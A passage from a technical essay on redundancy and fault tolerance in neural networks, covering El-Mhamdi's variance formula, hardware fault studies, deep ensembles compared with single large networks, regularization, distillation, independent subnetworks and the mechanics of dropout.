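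Their result for a whole network resembles the one for a simple sum. The variance is approximately p times the sum of the squares of the units' individual effects on the output. If each of n units in a layer has an effect of about 1/n, the variance is proportional to p/n and falls as the layer gets wider. If one unit has an effect of about 1 and the others have none, the variance stays at about p at any width. The mean error doesn't shrink with width in either case. However, El-Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the average change in a network's training loss (the measure of error that training minimises) is close to zero once training is complete, because small changes to the weights then no longer raise or lower it on average.

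The approximation holds only when failure probabilities are about one in a thousand or less, layers have at least about a hundred units, and the units have smooth activation functions. Neighbouring units must also compute similar things, so that widening the network produces a finer-grained version of the same structure. Duplicating units is one way to meet this condition. The theorem therefore shows how well near-copies protect against random loss, but it does not cover mistakes that the copies share.

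Under the formula, total variance is also lower when layers have balanced widths, since each layer adds a variance inversely proportional to its number of units. A very narrow layer can become a single point of failure in an otherwise wide network. Suppose two layers are equally fault-prone and equally important. If they share 1,000 units equally, the total variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004. If one has 900 units and the other 100, it is proportional to 1/900 + 1/100 ≈ 0.011, nearly three times as much.

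El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and found that the variance fell roughly as 1/n, as predicted. The training penalized differences between neighbouring units, so the result supports the formula under its own assumptions more than it describes ordinary training. They also compared three large image-recognition networks, VGG16, VGG19 and MobileNet, when one unit in a hundred failed. The networks with wider layers tolerated the failures better, but the comparison used a single image.

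A third experiment tested whether the formula could rank networks by the dropout rate used in training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks of about 100 units at ten dropout rates, then let 5 per cent of the units in the first layer fail. Ranking the networks by predicted variance put 3.6 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 25 to 32 per cent for predictions from a worst-case bound. The failure rate was far above the range the theory assumes, so the formula seems to be useful for comparisons even where its derivation doesn't strictly apply.

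To reach a very low risk of failure, they proposed running several copies of the whole network and taking the median answer. If each copy is acceptable more than two-thirds of the time, the risk falls exponentially with the number of copies. For the digits, they used layers of 500 units and 20 copies to keep the added loss below 0.009 in all but one case in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently and, as with von Neumann's last organ, that the part that takes the median works.

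### Redundancy in hardware

*Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) reviews a long dispute among engineers over whether neural networks in hardware need reliable components. Moore argued in 1989 that machines with so many parts would need high-quality parts. But Mozer had removed units from networks without harming their performance, and Tai reported that a Hopfield network, which stores patterns in the connections among its units, could tolerate losses of up to 40 per cent. Other researchers found that tolerance depended on the training method and even on the network's initial state.

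Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that training does not automatically make networks fault tolerant. He simulated small networks that sorted patterns into six classes. The smallest had just enough units to do the task, and the largest had about twice as many. A faulty connection did little harm, but a single faulty unit caused errors that he called surprisingly high. Adding units didn't always help, and some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Retraining the damaged networks reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. In networks this small, one unit can easily account for a large share of the output, and Piuri's faulty units sent wrong values instead of sending no signal.

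A larger network can be fragile too. Kulakov and colleagues taught 20 pairs of patterns to a network of 2,000 units and tested each level of damage 1,000 times. The probability of a correct output was 90 per cent when 2 per cent of the units were faulty, 60 per cent at 5 per cent, and 50 per cent at 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of the units in an equally weighted sum of 2,000 failed at random, the typical error after correction would be only 0.005. The network was probably more fragile partly because its signals followed the strongest connections, so each answer depended on relatively few units. Kulakov and colleagues concluded that designers have to build fault tolerance into a network.

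Replicating hidden units can help a network tolerate losing one, and a 1993 procedure by Emmerson and Damper does this. Replacing a unit with r copies, and dividing its outgoing weight by r, leaves the intact network's output unchanged but makes each copy less important. Suppose that five units have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and that the spare accuracy is 0.1. The network can survive any single loss with five copies of the first unit, three of the second and one of each of the others. This takes 11 units, whereas making five copies of every unit would take 25. Chiu and colleagues used a similar idea, duplicating the most important units and removing the least important. Piuri objected that an earlier scheme for distributing a network over many more units needed too many to be practical in hardware.

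Training can also produce protection that needs fewer units than copying does. Judd and Munro, in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, found that error-correcting schemes emerged when they trained networks with noisy hidden units. For example, five on-off units can distinguish four inputs with the patterns 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011, and if any one unit flips, the result is still closest to the correct pattern. Getting the same protection by keeping three copies of each of two units would take six. In either case, the next layer still has to read the patterns correctly.

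The assumption that units fail separately can also be wrong in hardware. Piuri noted that many digital designs save space by using one physical component for several units or connections in turn. A single broken component can then cause many errors at once. Faults in the power supply or the timing signals can stop the whole network, however evenly its weights are spread.

### Larger modules that withstood noise better

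*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) seems to contradict the idea that smaller groups are safer. Its experiment used reservoir networks made of modules. In a reservoir network, a fixed network with feedback connections transforms the input, and training adjusts mainly the connections that read out the answer. The networks had two memory tasks. One was to report whether the number of ones among the most recent digits was odd or even, and the other was to report whether the latest digit matched an earlier one.

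Each network began with one module of 20, 40, 60 or 80 units. Each time it mastered the task for one sequence length, Hamidi and colleagues added a module for the next. The new module reused the first one's internal connections but received new connections from the module before it. They either trained these new connections directly or trained a small second network to generate them. Once the networks could handle sequences of up to 40 digits, they added random noise to the connections between modules. Larger modules withstood the noise better on both tasks and with both training methods, which Hamidi and colleagues attributed to their greater internal redundancy.

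The modules in this experiment formed a chain in which each depended on the one before, rather than a set of alternatives, any one of which could succeed. The networks also differed in total size. A chain of 39 modules has 780 units if each module has 20, and 3,120 if each has 80. The result therefore supports giving each module in a chain more units, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues' formula for layers would suggest, and counts against making modules smaller without also making them able to replace one another.

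The way Hamidi and colleagues scaled the noise also favoured large modules. They fixed the total size of the disturbance regardless of the number of connections. If they measured that size in the usual way, as the square root of the summed squares, each connection between modules of 80 units received a quarter as much noise as one between modules of 20. If the units were equally active, the combined noise reaching each unit in the larger modules would be about half as large.

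Among modules with fewer than 60 units, generated connections withstood noise better than directly trained ones. The generated connections were also much more repetitive, so redundancy may explain this difference too. But the two kinds of connections differed in scale, and noise of the same absolute size would have affected larger weights less. A direct test of the conspiracy argument would keep the total number of units and the noise per connection constant, and vary only the size of modules that could replace one another.

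## Averaging several networks, and whether one large network does better

Separately trained networks are much like the ten independent conspiracies, because each network can do the whole task without the others. An ensemble combines such networks by averaging their predictions or taking a vote. Averaging can reduce the error even when every network works properly, but it helps less the more often the networks make the same mistakes.

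### How averaging reduces error

Suppose M networks each predict a number. Training involves chance, so each prediction differs from the training method's average prediction by a random amount with variance s. If any two of these deviations have correlation r, their covariance is rs. The variance of the sum of the predictions is the total of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances. Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M², so the variance of the average is

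[Ms + M(M − 1)rs]/M² = rs + (1 − r)s/M.

If n networks each have variance s and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance rs + (1 − r)s/n. With ten networks, this is 0.1s if r = 0 and 0.55s if r = 0.5. Ten networks with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore slightly worse than two independent ones, whose average has variance 0.5s. Adding networks shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below rs. Five networks remove 80 per cent of the variance that averaging can remove, and ten remove 90 per cent, whatever the correlation.

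Averaging doesn't reduce bias, which is the training method's average error. If the networks overestimate by 2 on average, so does an ensemble of any size. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so averaging helps most when variance makes up most of the error.

Losing a member also does little harm to an ensemble, as long as the averaging step uses only the remaining predictions. With ten networks and r = 0.5, losing one raises the variance from 0.55s to about 0.556s, and losing five raises it to 0.6s.

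The benefit of averaging can also be calculated from the predictions themselves. Let fᵢ be the prediction of network i, f̄ the average prediction and y the true value. Then

(f̄ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their disagreement. This follows from writing fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the networks. The cross-term disappears because the differences fᵢ − f̄ average to zero.

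For example, suppose the true value is 10 and three networks predict 9, 12 and 15. Their squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average 10. The average prediction is 12, and the squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 10 − 6 = 4. The first network alone does better, with a squared error of 1, because the identity guarantees only that the ensemble does at least as well as its members do on average.

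Making the members disagree more helps only if it raises their average error by less than it raises the disagreement. Adding independent random noise to each prediction increases both terms and, on average, leaves the ensemble slightly worse. The two formulas give the same expected ensemble error. For ten networks with r = 0.5, the expected disagreement, (1 − r)s(1 − 1/M), is 0.45s, and subtracting it from s gives 0.55s.

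Krogh and Vedelsby published this decomposition for numerical predictions in 1995. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for classification that replaces the squared error with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task with the same data. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains that the networks differ because each starts from different random weights and receives the training examples in different random batches. It also reports that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose experiments made the method popular in 2017, tried ensembles of 5 to 15 networks and found that five were already much better than one,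 while going beyond ten added little.

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) found much the same for networks that identify sleep stages. In tests of 100 random ensembles of each size, drawn from a pool of 20 networks, the gains diminished beyond about ten members. This matches the variance formula, by which ten members already provide nine-tenths of the possible reduction.

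In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that averaging networks that differed only in their initial weights, or only in the order of their training data, gave most of the benefit of varying both. They cite an explanation by Allen-Zhu and Li for data in which several features can each identify most examples but work best together. A single network tends to learn only one of these features, and which one depends on chance. To tell a 7 from a 1, for example, one network might rely on the top bar of the 7 and another on the corner at the bar's right end, and their average would use both.

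In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that training the best single design several times produced better ensembles than varying the members' designs. They had used an automated search to find the varied ensembles, whose members could differ in depth, width and other respects. They cautioned that they had tried only a simple search on one collection of images.

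Networks that share too much do disagree less. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) created ensembles by training one network part of the way, then continuing several times from that point with the data in different orders. The later the split, the less the networks disagreed. BatchEnsemble, which also saves resources, gives all the members the same main weights and each member its own small modification. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) concluded that the result was closer to a single network than to a true ensemble.

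### Ensembles on unfamiliar data

Early studies reported that deep ensembles handled unfamiliar data especially well. According to Abe and colleagues' review of this work, ensembles kept their accuracy better than other methods when the data changed, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Researchers attributed both advantages to disagreement among the members.

Recent experiments still find these benefits, although the gains in accuracy are modest. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* tested networks on heavily corrupted versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. A single network's accuracy fell from 94.1 per cent on clean images to 55.8 per cent on corrupted ones. A deep ensemble reached 57.5 per cent on the corrupted images, recovering less than 2 of the 38 percentage points lost. The ensemble's confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy, with the typical gap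 between the two falling from 0.32 for the single network to 0.21.

On corrupted images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent for a single network and 57.1 per cent for a deep ensemble. The ensemble's advantage was 2.7 points for the mildest corruption and 4 points for the most severe. These ensembles used several times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) as the single networks, so we can't tell from these results whether one larger network would have done as well.

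Abe and colleagues addressed this by comparing ensembles with single networks that were equally accurate on familiar data. They used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and trained further networks to form ensembles of four. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones, roughly along a straight line. The ensembles fell on the same line. They did better than their members on unfamiliar images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on familiar images predicted. Ensembles that mixed different designs had no special advantage either.

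In one comparison, an ensemble of four standard networks and a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. The two also improved on a single standard network for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones. The ensemble's members disagreed more on unfamiliar data, but no more than would be expected from the individual networks' uncertainty.

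These results are evidence against the claim that small ensembles have a particular advantage when conditions change. The ensembles tested had only a general advantage, which carried over to new conditions. Abe and colleagues still considered ensembles a reliable way to improve on a single network, because it isn't always easy to train a single network to match an ensemble.

The general advantage of ensembles can also be very small. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined graph neural networks, which learn from data about linked items. When the pattern of links changed, ensembles of five networks lost much of their accuracy and estimated uncertainty hardly better than a single network did.

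### Several small networks or one large one

A fair test of the conspiracy argument must give both sides the same resources, but the outcome can depend on which resource is equal. Srivastava and colleagues' comparison uses fifty people either way. Fifty people have 1,225 possible pairs, whereas ten groups of five have only 100 pairs within the groups, so the small groups have far fewer connections. Most experiments instead equalise the number of parameters or the amount of computation. In an ordinary layered network, halving the width of every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights. One network with 1,000 units per layer therefore has about as many weights as four with 500 units per layer, or sixteen with 250. The sixteen small networks have four times as many units in total as the large one, so these experiments favour small groups more than the original comparison does.

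Kondratyuk and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed to classify an image. On CIFAR-10, eight narrow networks matched the 95 per cent accuracy of one network four times as wide, using about 80 million operations instead of 150 million. On ImageNet, they tested EfficientNets, a family of networks of increasing size, starting with b0. Two b3 networks were more accurate than one b4 and needed fewer operations. But ensembles of b0 networks were much less accurate than b1 for the same amount of computation.

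*Wisdom of Committees* (2020) found the same pattern on ImageNet. Ensembles used computation more efficiently than the largest single networks, but single networks did better when the computation budget was small. The paper offers the possible explanation that averaging reduces variance but not bias. A small network has a large bias because it can't represent the task well, while a large network has little bias, so most of its remaining error is variance.

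In the most systematic of these image experiments, *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) divided each fixed budget of parameters equally among 1, 2, 4, 8 or more networks, changing only their width. One standard network with 36.8 million parameters classified 80.60 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Sixteen networks a quarter as wide, with the same total number of parameters, together reached 82.52 per cent.

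Dividing the budget among several networks helped for every task and type of network tested, including one that translated German into English, except when the budget was very small. Several medium-sized networks usually did better than either one wide network or a great many thin ones. As the budget grew, both the best number of networks and the best size for each tended to increase.

### How regularization affects the comparison

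An ensemble might outperform a large network only because the experimenters didn't train the large network properly. Large networks need regularization, which is any method that discourages overfitting. One common method is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero throughout training. Another is dropout, which is also related to averaging many networks.

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proved that, in a simplified setting with the right regularization, one large network predicts better than the average of several smaller ones. The setting is a random-feature model, in which the hidden units keep their random initial weights and training fits only the weights from those units to the output. A ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squares of the fitted weights, regularizes the model. Ruben and colleagues divided a fixed number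 of hidden units equally among several such models and averaged their predictions. With the best ridge penalty for each arrangement, the expected error was lowest for a single model and rose as the units were divided among more models.

In their analysis, an ensemble of M models has an error of

bias² + variance/M.

Ruben and colleagues treated the training data as given, so any mistake that the data cause in all the models counts as bias, and only the differences due to the random hidden units count as variance. These differences are independent, so averaging M models divides their variance by M. This matches the formula for uncorrelated networks, but it covers only the variance due to the hidden units. If the ridge penalty changes to keep the bias constant, this variance falls faster when extra hidden units go into a single model than when they go into additional models.

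Dividing the hidden units among several models does little harm if each model still has far more units than there are training examples, because the error then depends almost entirely on the total number of units. It can increase the error substantially when each model has far fewer units than examples, since the model's size then limits what it can learn. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the theory implies that a hundredfold increase in the number of units reduces the error by about 37 per cent if the models only get larger, and by about 21 per cent if the number of models and the size of each grow by the same factor.

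Ruben and colleagues tested the theory with 1,024 hidden units on this version of CIFAR-10, and the lowest achievable error increased with the number of models, as predicted. They also found that ensembles came close to their best performance over a wider range of ridge penalties. An ensemble may therefore be safer when nobody can tune the regularization carefully.

Chirkova and colleagues found that careful tuning didn't remove the advantage of ensembles, so poor regularization can't be the whole explanation for it. They ran their experiments both without regularization and with settings chosen separately for each network size. Tuning mainly helped the large networks in the image experiments, so the best ensembles there had fewer and larger members, but dividing the budget among several networks still worked better than using it all on one. The result of 82.52 per cent for sixteen networks,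 against 80.60 for one, comes from the tuned experiments. A second, more flexible search for good settings didn't remove the advantage either.

In ordinary networks, unlike random-feature models, the hidden units also learn. Ruben and colleagues suggested that this learning must be responsible if ensembles of ordinary networks do better than single ones despite good regularization. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation would fit this, because trained units can specialise in one useful feature at the expense of another, which random units can't do. Training the networks separately then gives each one a chance to learn a feature that the others missed.

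### When data are scarce

Kim and colleagues tested language models, which predict the next piece of a text. They assumed unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. With ordinary settings, larger networks eventually overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the settings for each size, and every increase in size improved the predictions. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual weight decay.

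They measured how well the networks predicted new text by the loss, which is lower when a network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They then fitted curves to the results to estimate the lowest loss each approach could reach.

| Approach, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One network, ordinary regularization | 3.75 |
| One network of unlimited size, tuned regularization | 3.43 |
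| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter networks | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for a large ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The difference between 3.43 and 3.34 means that the ensemble gives the correct token a probability about 9 per cent higher on average. These limits are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single network. According to Kim and colleagues' fitted curve, one network with the same total of 900 million parameters would have a loss of about 3.49.

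The members still had to be large enough. With 150 million parameters each, even an unlimited number of networks would do worse than the limit for a single large one. The best settings for ensemble members also differed from those for a network used alone. Large ensembles did better when each member trained longer with less weight decay, even though this made the members overfit more. Averaging can remove much of the resulting variance, and Kim and colleagues thought the extra fitting might help the members learn different things.

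*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion while accounting for the computation used in training. With 100 million tokens, an earlier method for choosing a network's size and training time reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at a moderate computing budget, and larger budgets made the loss worse. Baron and colleagues adjusted the regularization and divided large budgets among several networks. This reduced the loss to below 3.20 with ten times the computation, and the loss kept falling as they used more. They noted that a larger network overfits sooner, while adding members to an ensemble usually reduces overfitting. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also found that, with fixed data and a large computing budget, adding members was better than doubling the size of a single network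 by widening it.

Widening is only one way to improve a single network. The same experiments included two networks with about 170 million parameters each, and the deeper, narrower one had a loss 0.06 lower than the shallower, wider one. That difference is two-thirds of the gap between 3.43 and 3.34 in Kim and colleagues' estimates, although the two experiments used different data. A better design for the single network could change the result of a close comparison.

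Ensembles are favoured when data are scarce, because a large network can learn all the useful patterns in the examples and then begin to fit their noise. When data are plentiful, a network may see each example only once, and Baron and colleagues say that ensembles then play a smaller role. Similarly, in the theory of random features, dividing a network harms performance most when there are many more examples than units. Network size matters only relative to the amount of data, so a network that is too large for one training set may be too small to divide when trained on a larger one.

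Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found signs that ensembles also become more competitive as language models grow. They divided a model's avoidable loss into disagreement between ensemble members, which averaging removes, and loss that the members share. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the disagreement by about 31 per cent and the shared loss by about 42 per cent, so disagreement made up a larger share of the remaining avoidable loss. The exact shares are uncertain because nobody knows how much loss is unavoidable, but the trend was similar in the other families they tested.

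### Moving an ensemble's knowledge into one network

An ensemble that does best at a fixed budget can sometimes be replaced afterwards by a single smaller network. Kim and colleagues trained eight networks with 300 million parameters each, which together had a loss of 3.32. They then used the ensemble to generate new text, and trained a single network of the same size as each member on this text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of that size trained on the original data alone. The single network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement with one-eighth of the parameters.

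This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training several networks separately, and that they don't need to stay separate afterwards to predict well. Keeping them separate matters more for tolerating lost parts. If one of the eight networks fails, the other seven can still make predictions, whereas the single network has no backup.

### Independent sub-networks inside one network

Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, put several nearly independent sub-networks inside one network of ordinary size. During training, the network receives, for example, three unrelated images at once and has three outputs, each of which classifies one image. Features of the other two images don't help an output classify its own, so it learns to ignore them. After training, the network receives three copies of the same new image and averages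 the three outputs to get its answer. Only the first and last layers differ from those of a standard network, which adds about 0.03 per cent to the number of parameters.

Training separated the units into sub-networks, even though nothing in the design assigns them to one. Havasi and colleagues changed one image at a time and recorded which units responded. Almost every unit responded to changes in only one of the images, so it belonged to only one sub-network. The sub-networks also disagreed about as much as separately trained networks do. Having several outputs was not enough to create this independence. When all the outputs received the same image during training, they relied on the same features and made nearly identical predictions.

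On CIFAR-100, three sub-networks inside one network raised accuracy from 79.8 to 82.0 per cent on clean images and from 51.4 to 53.7 per cent on corrupted ones. Four separate full-sized networks did slightly better, with 82.7 and 54.1 per cent, but took about four times as long to evaluate. Havasi and colleagues also tested four separate networks of half the usual width, which together had about as many parameters as one ordinary network and reached 81.5 and 53.7 per cent. Several small networks therefore did better than one large one of roughly equal total size, on both clean and corrupted images. The gain was similar on both, which gives little reason to think that groups of small networks have a special advantage when conditions change.

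The sub-networks share a limited capacity, so each became less accurate as their number rose, and their average was most accurate with two to four of them. On ImageNet, a harder task, a standard network didn't have enough capacity for even two independent sub-networks. Havasi and colleagues got better results by showing both sub-networks the same image 60 per cent of the time during training, which allowed them to share features. Accuracy then rose from 76.1 to 77.5 per cent on clean images and from 40.5 to 43.3 per cent on corrupted ones. When both sub-networks were shown the same image nearly all the time, they became so alike that averaging them no longer helped.

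## Dropout: training a network with random parts missing

Dropout also trains sub-networks inside one network, but they overlap and share weights. It leaves out a different random set of units on each training case, which pushes the network to spread its computation over many units.

### The algorithm

Let p be the probability of keeping a unit. For each training case, the procedure in *Dropout* has four steps.

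1. Draw a random mask. For each unit, it contains a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, independently of the other units.
2. Multiply every unit's output by its number in the mask. Units with a 0 send nothing onwards, so the case passes through a thinned network made up of the remaining units.
3. Compare the thinned network's answer with the correct one, work out how a small change in each of its weights would alter the loss, and change those weights to reduce the loss. The weights of the missing units stay as they are.
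4. Put all the units back and draw a new mask for the next case.

In practice, a program handles the cases in batches. It gives each case its own mask and averages the weight changes over the batch before applying them.

After training, every unit stays in place. The next layer would then receive signals that are too strong, because each unit is present all the time instead of a fraction p of the time. Multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by p corrects this on average, so with p = 0.5 the weights are halved. Dividing the outputs of the kept units by p during training has the same effect, and the weights need no change afterwards.

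Typical settings keep 50 to 80 per cent of the hidden units and about 80 per cent of the inputs. If each unit is kept with probability p, only pn of a layer's n units are active on average, so the 2014 paper recommends enlarging the layer to at least n/p units. Training also takes two to three times as long, because each training case trains a different network.

### Averaging the thinned networks

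If dropout can remove any of n units, there are 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, one for each mask. One network that Hinton and colleagues used in 2012 had two hidden layers of 800 units each, which allow about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹ masks. Training went through the 60,000 MNIST training images 3,000 times, so it sampled at most 180 million masks. Almost none of the thinned networks is ever sampled, and each one that is sampled almost certainly trains on only one image.

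There are too many predictions to average one by one, but running the full network once with rescaled weights approximates the average. Hinton and colleagues pointed out a case in which this method is exact. If dropout removes half the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, halving the weights gives the geometric mean of all the thinned networks' predictions, adjusted so that the probabilities add up to 1. Softmax makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to that answer's score, and taking the geometric mean of these powers averages the scores. Each hidden unit contributes to a score in half of the thinned networks, so halving the weights produces the average score.

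For example, suppose two hidden units raise the score of "7" above the score of "1" by 2 and by 1. The four thinned networks have score differences of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so their probabilities for "7" are 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. With halved weights, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. The ordinary average of the four probabilities is 0.77.

With a second hidden layer, the match is only approximate, because a unit's response to its average input usually differs from the average of its responses. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested how much this matters in networks with two hidden layers of ten units, which are small enough to try all 1,048,576 masks. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-class tasks. The rescaled networks' error rates did not differ significantly from those of the exact geometric mean. Using the ordinary average instead never changed the error by more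 than 0.75 percentage points. *Dropout* reports that in a larger network for handwritten digits, it took about 50 randomly sampled thinned networks to match the rescaled network, and more samples helped only slightly.

### How dropout rewards spreading

The simplest case is a single output that adds up weighted inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and should equal a target t. Suppose that training divides the kept inputs by p, so that dropout doesn't change the output's average. Each mask number divided by p has mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p. The mask numbers are independent, so the variances of the terms add up, and the expected squared error is

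(t − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

The first term is the error of the intact network, and the second is a penalty that dropout adds. The factor in front of the sum is 1 at p = 0.5 and ¼ at p = 0.8. *Dropout* derives this result for linear regression and notes that the second term is a ridge penalty that is heavier for inputs that vary a lot.

For a given output, the penalty is smallest when all the units contribute equally. If the contributions add up to 1 and p is 0.5, the penalty is 1 when one unit contributes everything and 0.1 when ten units contribute equally.

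Contributions that cancel in the score still add to the penalty. The pair of units that distinguished a 7 from a 1 by subtracting the thickness of the pen stroke contributed 1.2 and −0.2 for the thin 7, so its penalty at p = 0.5 is 1.44 + 0.04 = 1.48. For the thick 1, the contributions were 0.9 and −0.9, and the penalty is 1.62, although the intact pair gives exactly the right score both times. The three separate detectors each contribute a third for the 7 and nothing for the 1, so their total penalty is 0.33 for the 7 and 0 for the 1.

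Training with dropout would also change the pair's weights. The best weights are about 0.28 for A's output and −0.05 for B's, so almost nothing is subtracted. Even then, the expected squared errors for the two digits add up to 0.68, compared with 0.25 for the three detectors with their best weights.

The figure of 0.25 is an instance of a general formula. Suppose that n units all output the same number x, the target is also x, and p is 0.5. Each unit should have the same weight, so let the total weight be W and each unit's share W/n. Relative to x², the expected squared error is

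(1 − W)² + W²/n.

This error is smallest when W = n/(n + 1), where it equals 1/(n + 1). It is 1/2 with one unit, 1/4 with three and 1/100 with 99. Since the best total weight is below 1, the intact network's output falls short of the target by x/(n + 1). This shortfall results from training with missing units, and it remains even if no unit goes missing after training.

Spreading the computation across more units also reduces the dropout penalty in deeper networks. Helmbold and Long analysed networks in which all the weights are equal and positive and every input is 1. If dropout removes on average half the units in each of d layers of n units, the penalty relative to the squared output is (1 + 1/n)ᵈ − 1. This is 1.59 for ten layers of ten units and 0.105 for ten layers of a hundred units.

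In networks with hidden units, however, dropout does not always add a penalty to the ordinary error. In another of their examples, two hidden units each sum the inputs 1 and −1, and the output sums the hidden units. The intact network outputs 0, so if the target is 8, its squared error is 64. The average squared error over the thinned networks is 54, because some of them lose the −1 and keep the 1. Dropout can therefore favour a network whose damaged versions do better on average than the intact one.

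### What copies are worth

Copies of a unit protect a network against dropout, according to the formula for identical units. The 2014 paper calls copying hidden units a poor solution, but that objection applies when the number of units is limited.

Suppose the target is the sum of many uncorrelated features of equal importance, and each unit can detect one of them. Ignoring a feature adds 1 to the error. One unit lowers this to ½, two lower it to ⅓, and three to ¼. The first unit therefore reduces the error by ½, and the second by only ⅙. With 100 units and 100 features, using one unit for each feature leaves a total error of 50, whereas using two units for each of 50 features leaves about 67. A second unit for a feature is worthwhile only if the features that still lack a detector are less than a third as important as that feature.

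The penalty depends only on the size of each contribution, so if two units have equal outputs, it is the same whether the second is a copy of the first or detects the same thing in a different way. A unit that works differently may make mistakes that cancel some of the original's, but this benefit appears in the other term of the formula, the error of the intact network. Dropout therefore encourages redundancy in general, and any pressure to make the redundant units different has to come from the training data.

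### The results of 2012 and 2014

Dropout became popular because it substantially reduced errors on the standard tests of the time. The table gives some of these results. Those for speech and ImageNet come from Hinton and colleagues, and the rest come from *Dropout*.

| Task | Error without dropout (%) | Error with dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech sounds (TIMIT) | 22.7 | 19.7 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 15.60 | 12.61 |
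| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 43.48 | 37.20 |
| House numbers in street photographs | 3.95 | 2.55 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 48.6 | 42.4 |

Some of these comparisons gave dropout an advantage, because Hinton and colleagues chose the network design that did best with dropout for speech, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that design might not be the best one without it. The 2014 paper partly addresses this concern by testing six designs, with two to four hidden layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, on handwritten digits. Dropout reduced the error in all six, with the same settings throughout.

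The best published result for a standard network on MNIST was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Dropping half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110. Part of this gain came from max-norm regularization, which these networks also used and which caps the combined size of the weights entering each unit. In the 2014 paper's comparison of methods on one network design, the error was 1.62 per cent with weight decay, 1.35 with max-norm alone and 1.05 with max-norm and dropout. Max-norm therefore accounts for nearly half of the improvement over weight decay.

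Dropout is also a crude way of averaging models. A Bayesian neural network averages over many settings of the weights and gives more influence to those that explain the data better. On a small genetics data set, a standard network scored 440, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian network 623 (higher is better). The dropout network had thousands of hidden units and the Bayesian network only a few tens, so the difference in their scores may not come only from how they average. The 2014 paper recommends dropout mainly because Bayesian networks are slow to train and hard to enlarge.

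The evidence that dropout improves individual units comes largely from pictures of what they detect. Besides the autoencoders described earlier, Hinton and colleagues compared digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 500 units, trained with and without dropout. First-layer units trained with dropout responded to simple, stroke-like patterns, while those trained without it were hard to interpret. *Dropout* also reports that fewer units were strongly active at once with dropout, and that average activity in the autoencoders fell from about 2.0 to 0.7.

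The 2014 paper also tried dropout on restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn common patterns in their input without labels. In this case, however, the standard machine learned sharply defined strokes, while the machine with dropout learned coarser features. Clean strokes are therefore not a reliable sign that dropout has reduced co-adaptation.

### Does dropout work as an ensemble?

If dropout's benefit came from averaging independent errors, as an ensemble's does, thinned networks with separate weights should perform at least as well as those with shared weights.

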